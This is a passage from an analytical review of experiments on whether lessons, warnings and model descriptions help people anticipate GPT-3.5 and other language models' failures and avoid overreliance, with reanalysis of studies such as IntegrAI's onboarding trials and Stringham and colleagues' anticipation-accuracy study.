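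Later experiments partly support the idea. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on whether people notice and check a chatbot's mistakes. It cites work by Mark Steyvers and colleagues in which people's confidence matched a model's accuracy better when the model's explanations reflected its actual confidence. But in a large experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanations were visibly inconsistent. GPT-3.5's explanations could therefore have helped when they expressed doubt and done harm when they made a wrong answer sound convincing. A trial with and without explanations would show which effect was larger.

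The card may be an equally important reason. Everyone in the MMLU trial saw it, including people without lessons, and it already listed GPT-3.5's accuracy by subject:

| Subject | GPT-3.5's accuracy on the card |
|---|---|
| Psychology and sociology | 86% |
| Management and marketing | 85% |
| Logical fallacies | 78% |
| Elementary maths | 60% |
| High school statistics | 59% |
| Moral scenarios | 44% |
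| Machine learning | 43% |
| Global facts | 42% |

IntegrAI's lessons covered many of the same topics as the card, with descriptions such as "Questions related to psychology and neuroscience". The "untaught" group had read the card's short list of the model's strengths and weaknesses, so the trial measured only what the lessons added to it. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that the card may have helped this group. Measuring how much would have required another group that used GPT-3.5 without seeing the card.

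The published descriptions also help show whether bad descriptions were to blame, as the poor results of Stringham and colleagues' recovery test suggest. Most of the MMLU descriptions name a clear subject, probably because IntegrAI had the subject names when it searched for regions. One exception covers "algebra, biology, public relations, and statistics", which would be of little use. A more serious problem is that none of the descriptions mentions machine learning or moral scenarios, two of the model's three worst subjects. IntegrAI looks for regions where a change in reliance would help, so it may have passed over these subjects because people did little better on them than the model. In this trial, vague wording seems to have hurt the lessons less than repeating what people had already read and leaving out some of the model's worst subjects.

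### Warnings attached to individual items

The clearest evidence that descriptions can reduce overreliance comes from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). People in the study didn't have to remember the descriptions, because a short warning appeared beside each item of a kind that the AI often got wrong. In one version, people read that the model was 20% accurate for this type of item, and in another, that it confused two categories 80% of the time.

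The researchers chose the failure patterns and wrote the warnings themselves, then made up the AI's answers to fit the patterns. Each participant labelled 30 items in one of three tasks. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items, 2 of the 5 that fit one failure pattern and 1 of the 5 that fit another.

| Task | Weak group with two of five right | Weak group with one of five right |
|---|---|---|
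| Spot fake hotel reviews | Reviews of under 50 words | Reviews with more than three exclamation marks |
| Label satellite images | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
| Identify birds | Cactus wrens and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

In each task, one group worked alone, one worked with the AI, and one worked with both the AI and the warnings. The study had 225 participants, 25 per group, and the researchers excluded 16 of the 225.

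People with the AI and the warnings were significantly more accurate than people working alone in the review and bird tasks, but not in the satellite image task. That comparison includes the benefit of having an AI at all. Comparing people who had the AI and the warnings with people who had only the AI isolates the effect of the warnings, and that difference was not significant overall in any of the three tasks. Blanchard and colleagues summarize the study as showing better error checking and more appropriate reliance in all three, which is more favourable than the results.

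The exception was the woodpeckers, on which people who had the AI without warnings did significantly worse than people working alone. The warnings removed this harm. Since the AI was wrong on four of the five woodpeckers each person saw, accuracy on them mostly measures how often people accepted its wrong answers. This result is good evidence that a warning about one kind of input can reduce overreliance. The warning probably worked so well because people could tell the two woodpecker species apart once they knew to look, and because it named the other species to consider.

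The other weak groups show when a warning doesn't help. People could already identify about 90% of the satellite images on their own and noticed most of the AI's mistakes without a warning. With the hotel reviews, warnings made no significant difference in either weak group, and Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people didn't know whether to overrule the AI. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right on only one of five reviews with many exclamation marks, a person who always chose the opposite answer would get four right. People apparently didn't realize this, so a warning may need to state what to do as well as how often the AI fails.

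Warning people about one kind of item might also put them off using the AI for everything else. The worry is reasonable, since Anthis and colleagues found that people bid less to use a tool after seeing it make more errors. Cabrera and colleagues found no such effect on ordinary items. They argue that the warnings encouraged people to use the AI on these items, because its errors now seemed confined to a few predictable kinds. People were more accurate on ordinary items with the AI than without it, but in the bird task, where the comparison is reported directly, the warnings made no significant difference. It is safer to conclude only that the warnings did no obvious harm on ordinary items. The warnings also didn't significantly change how helpful or trustworthy people rated the AI.

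The warnings may also take practice to use. On the hotel reviews, people who had them did no better at the start than people who had the AI without warnings, but they improved by about 0.6 percentage points per item, or roughly 18 points over the session. Cabrera and colleagues looked for this pattern only after collecting the data, so it needs a separate test. If it holds up, trials as short as 15 or 20 items could underestimate what people eventually learn.

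These results don't carry over directly to lessons, because the software recognized each weak item for the user, whereas someone who has taken a lesson has to recognize such items from memory. In this respect the warnings are closer to IntegrAI's recommendations than to its teaching. The warnings also came from researchers who knew the true patterns, so the study shows what accurate descriptions might achieve but doesn't show how well automatically generated ones would work.

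### Telling people what a model does well

Guidance can describe a model's strengths as well as its failures, which is useful where people reject good answers. A short list of strengths may also be easier to follow than a long list of exceptions. IntegrAI's lessons include both. The marketing lesson, for example, would give someone who had been answering alone about 52 more correct answers per 100 questions.

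The 2023 trials don't show which kind of advice helps more, because participants got both. The rise in use of the traffic-light detector fits the idea that people mainly learned to accept more good answers, but it could also reflect practice. Cabrera and colleagues suggest testing descriptions of an AI's strengths, though they tested only descriptions of cases where it does poorly. A fair comparison would use the same regions to teach one group of people where to use the model, another where not to, and a third both. It would then measure how often each group accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones.

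### General warnings and explanations of how AI works

Most recent experiments test something simpler than teaching people about particular failures. Of the 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' main table, only the study by Cabrera and colleagues told people how accurate an AI was on particular kinds of input. Blanchard and colleagues class two others as involving kinds of content, but one studied political debates with GPT-4 and the other trained consultants to write better prompts. None of the 18 compared how carefully people checked answers in riskier and safer categories. The 2025 and 2026 experiments on warnings therefore provide little evidence about failure patterns, whether researchers or algorithms identify them, but they do show what happens when a warning gives people no way to tell good answers from bad ones.

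In a randomized trial published in 2026 by Yavuz Selim Kıyak and colleagues, medical students made diagnoses with ChatGPT's help. The standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how much of its advice they took. A 2025 experiment by Jessica Bo and colleagues tested three measures on 400 people, who answered logic questions and estimated quantities in images: showing a disclaimer, highlighting words where the model's uncertainty was high, and giving advice from which people had to work out the answer themselves. Each measure reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but the measures generally didn't make reliance more appropriate. In some conditions, people became more confident after poor decisions.

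A general warning can reduce overreliance without improving decisions. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and a warning makes people reject ten of its answers at random. On average, they reject three wrong answers and seven right ones.

In another 2025 experiment, Emily Spearing and colleagues tried to make people sceptical of AI as a source of information. The intervention lowered people's general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims that an AI had written. It would have looked successful if the researchers had only asked about trust, which is a good reason for trials of teaching to record what people do with wrong answers.

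Explaining how a model works can lead people to make worse decisions with it. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, asked 48 people with little experience of AI writing tools to write a cover letter with one. The researchers wrote two introductory videos, one that explained only how to use the tool and one that also explained how it worked. They planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of the tool's suggestions. People who had seen the fuller explanation understood the tool better and found it easier to use, but they tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions, and their letters contained more grammatical errors.

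Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the tool made people trust it too much. The study was small, and an eight-person pilot had the opposite result, with flawed suggestions making up 11% of those accepted after the fuller explanation and 22% after the shorter one. Still, the study's result is relevant to the cards in the 2023 trials, which combined accuracy figures with facts about how the model was trained. People can use the accuracy figures to see where to be careful, but the facts about training may only make them feel that they understand the model.

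People who use a chatbot freely have to work out what to ask and which details to include, as well as judge each answer. In a randomized study that Blanchard and colleagues describe, 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios, some with a language model's help. The models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when tested alone, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, and chose the right next step no more often than people using their ordinary resources. In the 2023 trials, by contrast, people who had the model's help saw a ready-made question or photograph with the model's answer beside it. A lesson that improves decisions in that setting may help less when people use a chatbot freely.

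## Whether taught users can predict the model's failures

The 2023 trials used team accuracy to evaluate IntegrAI's lessons. Stringham and colleagues argue that this measure can miss successful teaching. Someone may learn that a model is unreliable on a question and still have no better answer. They can then use the model's answer despite their doubts, or guess.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 multiple-choice questions right, and a user who knows nothing about the subject would get 25 right by guessing. Before the lesson, the user expects the model to be right every time and accepts all its answers. After the lesson, the user expects it to be wrong every time.

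| Out of 100 questions | Before the lesson | After it, if the user guesses instead | After it, if the user still uses the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct expectations about the model | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Right final answers | 40 | 25 | 40 |
| Wrong answers accepted from the model | 60 | 0 | 60 |

If the user guesses, team accuracy falls by 15 points. A user who has to answer and wants the best score has reason to keep using the model, which leaves team accuracy unchanged. In both cases, team accuracy doesn't show that the user learned anything.

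Stringham and colleagues propose measuring anticipation accuracy instead. People only have to judge in advance whether the model will succeed or fail, so their own skill at the question doesn't affect the score.

Anticipation accuracy doesn't measure overreliance. In the last column, the user anticipates the model's failures better than before but still accepts 60 wrong answers. Knowing when a model fails is most useful to people who can turn to something else, such as a textbook or a colleague. Stringham and colleagues leave open how to help people who know they shouldn't use the model but can't do the task themselves.

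### Scoring a prediction

Anticipation accuracy can be misleading when the model is usually right or usually wrong. If a model is right 90% of the time, a user who always expects it to be right scores 90% without knowing anything about where it fails.

Another problem is that a good lesson about any group with an error ratio below 1 would lower anticipation accuracy, even if wrong answers do enough harm to justify the warning. In a group with error ratio r, someone who follows the warning and always expects failure is correct on r/(1 + r) of the questions. At the 0.5 cutoff, that is one third, compared with two thirds for someone who ignores the warning and always expects success.

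Vafa and colleagues use a score that can correct for this. For each question it is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and b is the person's belief, from 0 to 1, that the model will be right. The weight α sets how much a correctly predicted failure counts compared with a correctly predicted success. In the earlier group of 90 fraction questions, the model got 30 wrong and 60 right. With α = 1, always expecting success scores 60 and always expecting failure scores 30. With α = 3, expecting success still scores 60, but expecting failure scores 90. The two are equal at α = 2, the weighting for which a 0.5 cutoff makes sense.

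### What untaught people expect

Vafa and colleagues' survey shows what people expect of a model when nobody has taught them about it. People made a guess about an unnamed model, saw one of its answers, and could then revise their guess. The questions came from 79 tasks in MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks chosen to be difficult for language models.

The researchers trained several programs to predict when people would change their minds. The best was a small language model called BERT. Given one pair of questions that changed someone's belief and one that didn't, it ranked the first pair higher 81% of the time. A program given only whether the model's first answer was right did so 60% of the time. On average, BERT predicted a change of mind 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. The difficulty of the questions also seemed to matter. In one example, seeing a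 model correctly answer an easy question about colour was unlikely to change what people expected on a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer to the easy question was more likely to change it.

These would be sensible ways to judge a person, but they can fail with a language model. In three examples, people saw a right answer from Llama-2 70B and became more confident about a second question, which the model then got wrong:

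- It worked out an economic quantity correctly but failed a short sum with brackets.
- It kept track of which positions three footballers were playing, then failed an almost identical puzzle.
- It correctly answered a question about Hume's view of morality, then couldn't tell which of two short stories described something clearly wrong.

A lesson could warn people about the first and third of these failures. The footballer failure is harder to warn about, because no simple description separates the puzzle the model solved from the one it didn't.

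Vafa and colleagues also conclude that larger models can mislead cautious users more than smaller ones do, but the evidence for this is weak. They calculated the weighted score for eight models, scaled so that 1 is perfect. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. When users would rely on a model only if they were at least 99% sure it was right, GPT-4 had the worst score, but all eight scores fell between 0.379 and 0.392. The calculation used 500 sampled pairs of questions and BERT's predictions of people's beliefs. A safer conclusion is that GPT-4's advantage disappeared when wrong answers counted much more than right ones.

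Other studies find similar habits. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people assumed that what is hard for humans is also hard for a language model. UC Irvine (2025) describes work by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, which found that people generally overestimate how accurate language models' answers are. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, participants overestimated AI agents relative to themselves and never fully learned the agents' strengths and weaknesses.

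The bids in Anthis and colleagues' diagram experiment roughly measure how far people adjust to what they see. With a 50-cent reward, someone who cared only about their average winnings would bid 50 cents multiplied by their estimate of the chance of success. People bid an average of 27 cents after seeing one error in ten attempts and 21 cents after seeing five, which implies estimates of 54% and 42%. A 40-point difference in the success rate they saw therefore changed the implied estimate by only 12 points. Some of the caution was reasonable, because success also depended on the instructions people wrote for the tool, and people who dislike risk bid less. Even so, experience seems to have had a fairly weak effect.

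### The study of taught users

Stringham and colleagues tested whether lessons improve these predictions. They reused questions and guidelines from the 2023 MMLU trial, so the lessons were about GPT-3.5. For each of 20 multiple-choice questions, participants said whether they would use the AI, would not use it or were uncertain, and why. They then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, practised with feedback, and repeated the same 20 questions without feedback.

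The researchers first tried to recruit people online, but in a pilot with six participants, some gave nonsensical explanations and some misunderstood the task. After they rewrote the instructions, they trusted only two of six responses. They instead recruited 20 people (doctoral students in language processing and their friends) through their own network. This made the task easier to explain, but the results come from people who could ask the researchers questions and may have wanted the study to succeed.

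Anticipation accuracy rose for 18 of the 20 participants, and the average improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.0009). The researchers also report a Cohen's d of 0.88, which they describe as a large effect. Cohen's d divides an average difference by a measure of how much individual results vary. In this study, the reported figures fit

d = average change / standard deviation of people's changes

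because multiplying 0.88 by √20 gives a t-statistic of 3.9, which matches the p-value. Calculated this way, d measures how consistent the improvement was, not how big it was. If everyone had improved by between one and three points, d could be just as large.

People without graduate training in computer science improved by 20 percentage points, and the rest improved by 11. Stringham and colleagues suggest that people who know less about language models have more to gain from lessons. That is plausible, but with 20 people split into two groups, the difference could easily be chance. Some participants still did badly after the lessons, with scores as low as 25%.

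### Results by subject

Results differed greatly between subjects, which the averages don't show. The last column of the table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy for the subjects whose accuracy was listed on the information card from the 2023 trial. The card combined psychology and sociology into one figure, and management and marketing into another.

| Subject | Before | After | Named in the lessons | GPT-3.5's accuracy |
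|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 0.13 | 0.87 | yes | 42% |
| Questions matching no guideline | 0.00 | 0.63 | no | – |
| Sociology | 0.33 | 0.67 | yes | 86% |
| Elementary maths | 0.60 | 0.92 | yes | 60% |
| Logical fallacies | 0.36 | 0.64 | yes | 78% |
| High school psychology | 0.47 | 0.73 | yes | 86% |
| Public relations | 0.24 | 0.47 | yes | – |
| Marketing | 0.50 | 0.67 | yes | 85% |
| Business ethics | 0.67 | 0.83 | no | – |
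| High school government and politics | 0.50 | 0.63 | yes | – |
| High school computer science | 0.33 | 0.33 | no | – |
| Anatomy | 0.50 | 0.40 | no | – |
| High school statistics | 0.50 | 0.31 | no | 59% |
| Machine learning | 0.50 | 0.08 | no | 43% |
| Moral scenarios | 0.64 | 0.12 | no | 44% |

Taught users improved on every subject named in the lessons, and most on global facts, which asks for figures such as a country's military spending. People may expect a computer to be good at recalling facts, so a lesson can usefully point out this weakness.

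Among the six subjects the lessons didn't name, results improved in business ethics, stayed the same in computer science and got worse in the other four. Stringham and colleagues attribute the declines to people applying guidelines to questions they weren't meant for. The moral scenarios, for example, are short stories in which the reader judges whether someone did wrong. Participants expected the model to fail on 16 of these before the lessons and on only 3 afterwards. The lessons had taught them that GPT-3.5 is good at sociology, and the researchers suggest that participants treated moral questions as a kind of sociology.

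If that is right, the lessons increased the risk of overreliance. The percentages imply 25 answers about moral scenarios, so people predicted failure in 13 fewer of them. If they used the model in all 13 cases instead, they would accept about seven more wrong answers at its usual accuracy of 44%. The mistake resembles the one in Vafa and colleagues' example, where people who saw a model correctly answer a question about Hume expected it to judge a moral scenario correctly too. Describing a strength in words didn't stop people from overgeneralizing from it, and may have encouraged them to.

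People can also apply a warning about a weakness too broadly, which leads them to rely on the model too little. After learning that GPT-3.5 is weak at quantitative questions, participants expected it to succeed on 10 high school statistics questions instead of 16. This lowered their score, but they had arguably drawn the right conclusion. GPT-3.5 got 59% of statistics questions right overall, almost the same as its 60% on elementary maths, where avoiding the model raised people's scores. Similarly, people became less willing to use the model for machine learning, where it was wrong more often than right. Stringham and colleagues count both changes as failures to match questions to the right descriptions, but the changes look more like useful generalizations for deciding when to rely on the model.

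The fall on moral scenarios might have another cause. The training told participants they could answer "uncertain" when no guideline covered a question. No guideline mentioned moral scenarios, so a careful participant might have switched from "would not use" to "uncertain". That would lower the score without making anyone more likely to accept a wrong answer. The published counts show how many predictions of failure disappeared but not what replaced them. Participants gave a reason for each choice, so the researchers could check how many had sociology in mind.

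Lessons could reduce this kind of stretching by stating where a strength ends. "Good at sociology, but not at judging whether someone acted wrongly" is short enough to remember. To write such a lesson, researchers have to find questions that people are likely to confuse with the group, which are not necessarily the ones with the closest embeddings. One way is to give people a draft lesson and record which questions they apply it to.

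### Questions that matched no guideline

To see whether people would apply the guidelines too widely, Stringham and colleagues added questions that matched none of them. Participants correctly recognized that none applied 63% of the time after the lessons, compared with 0% of the time before.

The score of zero is weak evidence of how well people could predict the model's failures. Before the lessons, participants hadn't seen any descriptions, so they couldn't tell that a question fell outside them. An untaught person who correctly predicted that the model would get such a question right would apparently still score zero. The rise to 63% shows that people learned what the guidelines covered, which is useful, but it isn't an improvement in predicting the model.

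This matters because these questions may account for most of the reported gain. The paper says the researchers added five of them to each set. The 2023 test had 15 questions, and 20 participants answering 20 questions twice gives the reported total of 800 responses, so the five were almost certainly part of the 20. If they counted towards each person's score like the others, they alone raised the average by

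5/20 × 0.63 = 0.16

or 16 percentage points. This is a rough calculation from the published figures, not a result that Stringham and colleagues report. The average gain for all participants must lie between the two groups' gains of 11 and 20 points. The five questions would therefore account for at least about four fifths of it. On the other 15 questions, the average change would be somewhere between a fall of 6 points and a rise of 6.

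A simple average of the 14 subjects in the table gives a rise of 10 points, which is more than this range allows, probably because some of the subjects that got worse came up more often. The counts imply 32 answers about statistics and 25 about moral scenarios, against an average of about 21 per subject. The lessons may therefore have helped on some ordinary questions, but the overall gain is poor evidence that they did. Reporting the results again without the five added questions would show how much of the effect remains.

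### Learning the lesson or predicting the model

It also isn't entirely clear what participants had to get right on the other questions. Stringham and colleagues define their measure as predicting whether the model will succeed or fail, but they write in an appendix caption that they evaluated people on choosing the correct options "based on the onboarding". These tests differ because a person who follows a wrong guideline perfectly would do well on the second and badly on the first.

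The results for elementary maths suggest the second description may be more accurate. After learning the guideline that the model was likely to fail at maths, participants scored 0.92. But GPT-3.5 gets about 60% of elementary maths questions right, so someone who always predicted failure would normally be correct only about 40% of the time. Either the test happened to use questions the model got wrong, or people scored points for following the guideline whether or not the model failed.

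Participants also said whether they would use the AI, which is a slightly different judgement from whether it will be right. In the example at the start, a user who can only guess should still use a model that is right 40% of the time, even though they expect it to be wrong, and a strong student might decline to use one that is right 90% of the time. Asking "Will the AI get this question right?" would separate the two judgements.

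The result is harder to interpret because the study had no control group, which could have read something unrelated between the two rounds. People saw the same questions twice, so they had more time to think about them, and some may have changed their answers because they assumed the researchers expected them to. These effects don't easily explain the jump on global facts, because a second look at a question about military spending doesn't reveal that GPT-3.5 is bad at such questions. But an average change of a few points could easily come from repetition.

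### Whether the measure explains the earlier result

Stringham and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure can change whether teaching seems to work, because lessons improved anticipation accuracy in their study but didn't improve team accuracy on MMLU in Mozannar and colleagues' 2023 trial. The example with 100 questions shows that this reasoning is sound, but the comparison doesn't isolate the measure because the two studies differed in other ways. The 2023 trial compared separate groups of about 50 people recruited online, while the later study compared 20 acquaintances with themselves. People in the 2023 trial could also read GPT-3.5's answer and explanation before deciding whether to rely on it, and even those without lessons had seen a card listing its accuracy on global facts and other subjects. To test the effect of the measure, researchers would need to record both kinds of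 accuracy for the same people.

Another difficulty is that IntegrAI wrote the guidelines. Stringham and colleagues had suggested that noise in IntegrAI's descriptions might explain why teaching failed in 2023. If the descriptions were too noisy to teach users with, they should not have helped people predict the model's failures either.

The two findings could both be right if the 2023 descriptions were better than IntegrAI's low recovery scores suggest. Those scores came from newly written descriptions, while most of the 2023 ones name a recognizable subject, and people clearly understood them. If the 2023 descriptions were better, noise in them is a less likely cause of the earlier result, though gaps in what they covered could still have mattered.

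Alternatively, people may have learned the guidelines well and scored points for following them, whether or not the guidelines were accurate. The descriptions could then be as noisy as the recovery scores suggest, and the study wouldn't detect it. Comparing people's predictions with GPT-3.5's actual answers, which the researchers already have, would help decide between these explanations.

### From predicting failures to acting on them

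Even people who can predict a model's failures may not act on this. Taught participants in the 2022 trial often didn't follow accurate rules they had written themselves, and in Rismani and colleagues' study, people who understood a writing tool better tended to accept more of its mistakes.

Li, Liu and colleagues, in *I would have completely trusted the LLM's response*, looked for this gap among 19 high school students on a summer course in 2025. The students had a two-and-a-half-hour lesson on why language models make things up and how to check their answers. Before and after the lesson, they answered questions about current events, such as whether Beyoncé had come to Chicago on a recent tour, and found ten links to support one side of a debate. The researchers logged what the students did and also asked them about it.

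Before the lesson, all the students said they knew language models can be wrong, but they couldn't explain in any depth how or why. Afterwards, their knowledge improved, and on the questions about current events they were much more likely to choose a suitable tool or check the answers. Their behaviour hardly changed when they looked for links, even though the lesson had covered invented citations. The study was small and had no control group, but it shows why a test of knowledge can't replace a test of behaviour.

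Participants in Stringham and colleagues' study only said what they would do. They had no deadline or assignment to finish, and a wrong choice had no consequences for them. That may have made it easy to say they wouldn't use the AI. A student who has to find ten links by the end of a lesson might use it anyway.

Bidding, as in Anthis and colleagues' experiment, would give people a reason to report what they really expect. A taught group and an untaught group could bid for the chance to win 50 cents if the model answers a question correctly. The questions would be new to both groups, and the payments would depend on the model's real answers. People who had learned where the model fails would bid less than the untaught group on questions it gets wrong, and no less on questions it gets right. Reporting the average bid separately for each kind of question would show whether taught people had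 learned to tell the two kinds apart or were just bidding less on everything.

Such a trial wouldn't have to be very large. If the average gain in Stringham and colleagues' study was about 15 points, a d of 0.88 implies that gains had a standard deviation of about 17 points. With that much variation, comparing gains between two groups of about 45 people each would have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point advantage for the taught group. Paying each person $15, as Stringham and colleagues did, would cost about $1,350 before any winnings. Bids may vary more than stated choices, so a careful researcher would run a pilot first.
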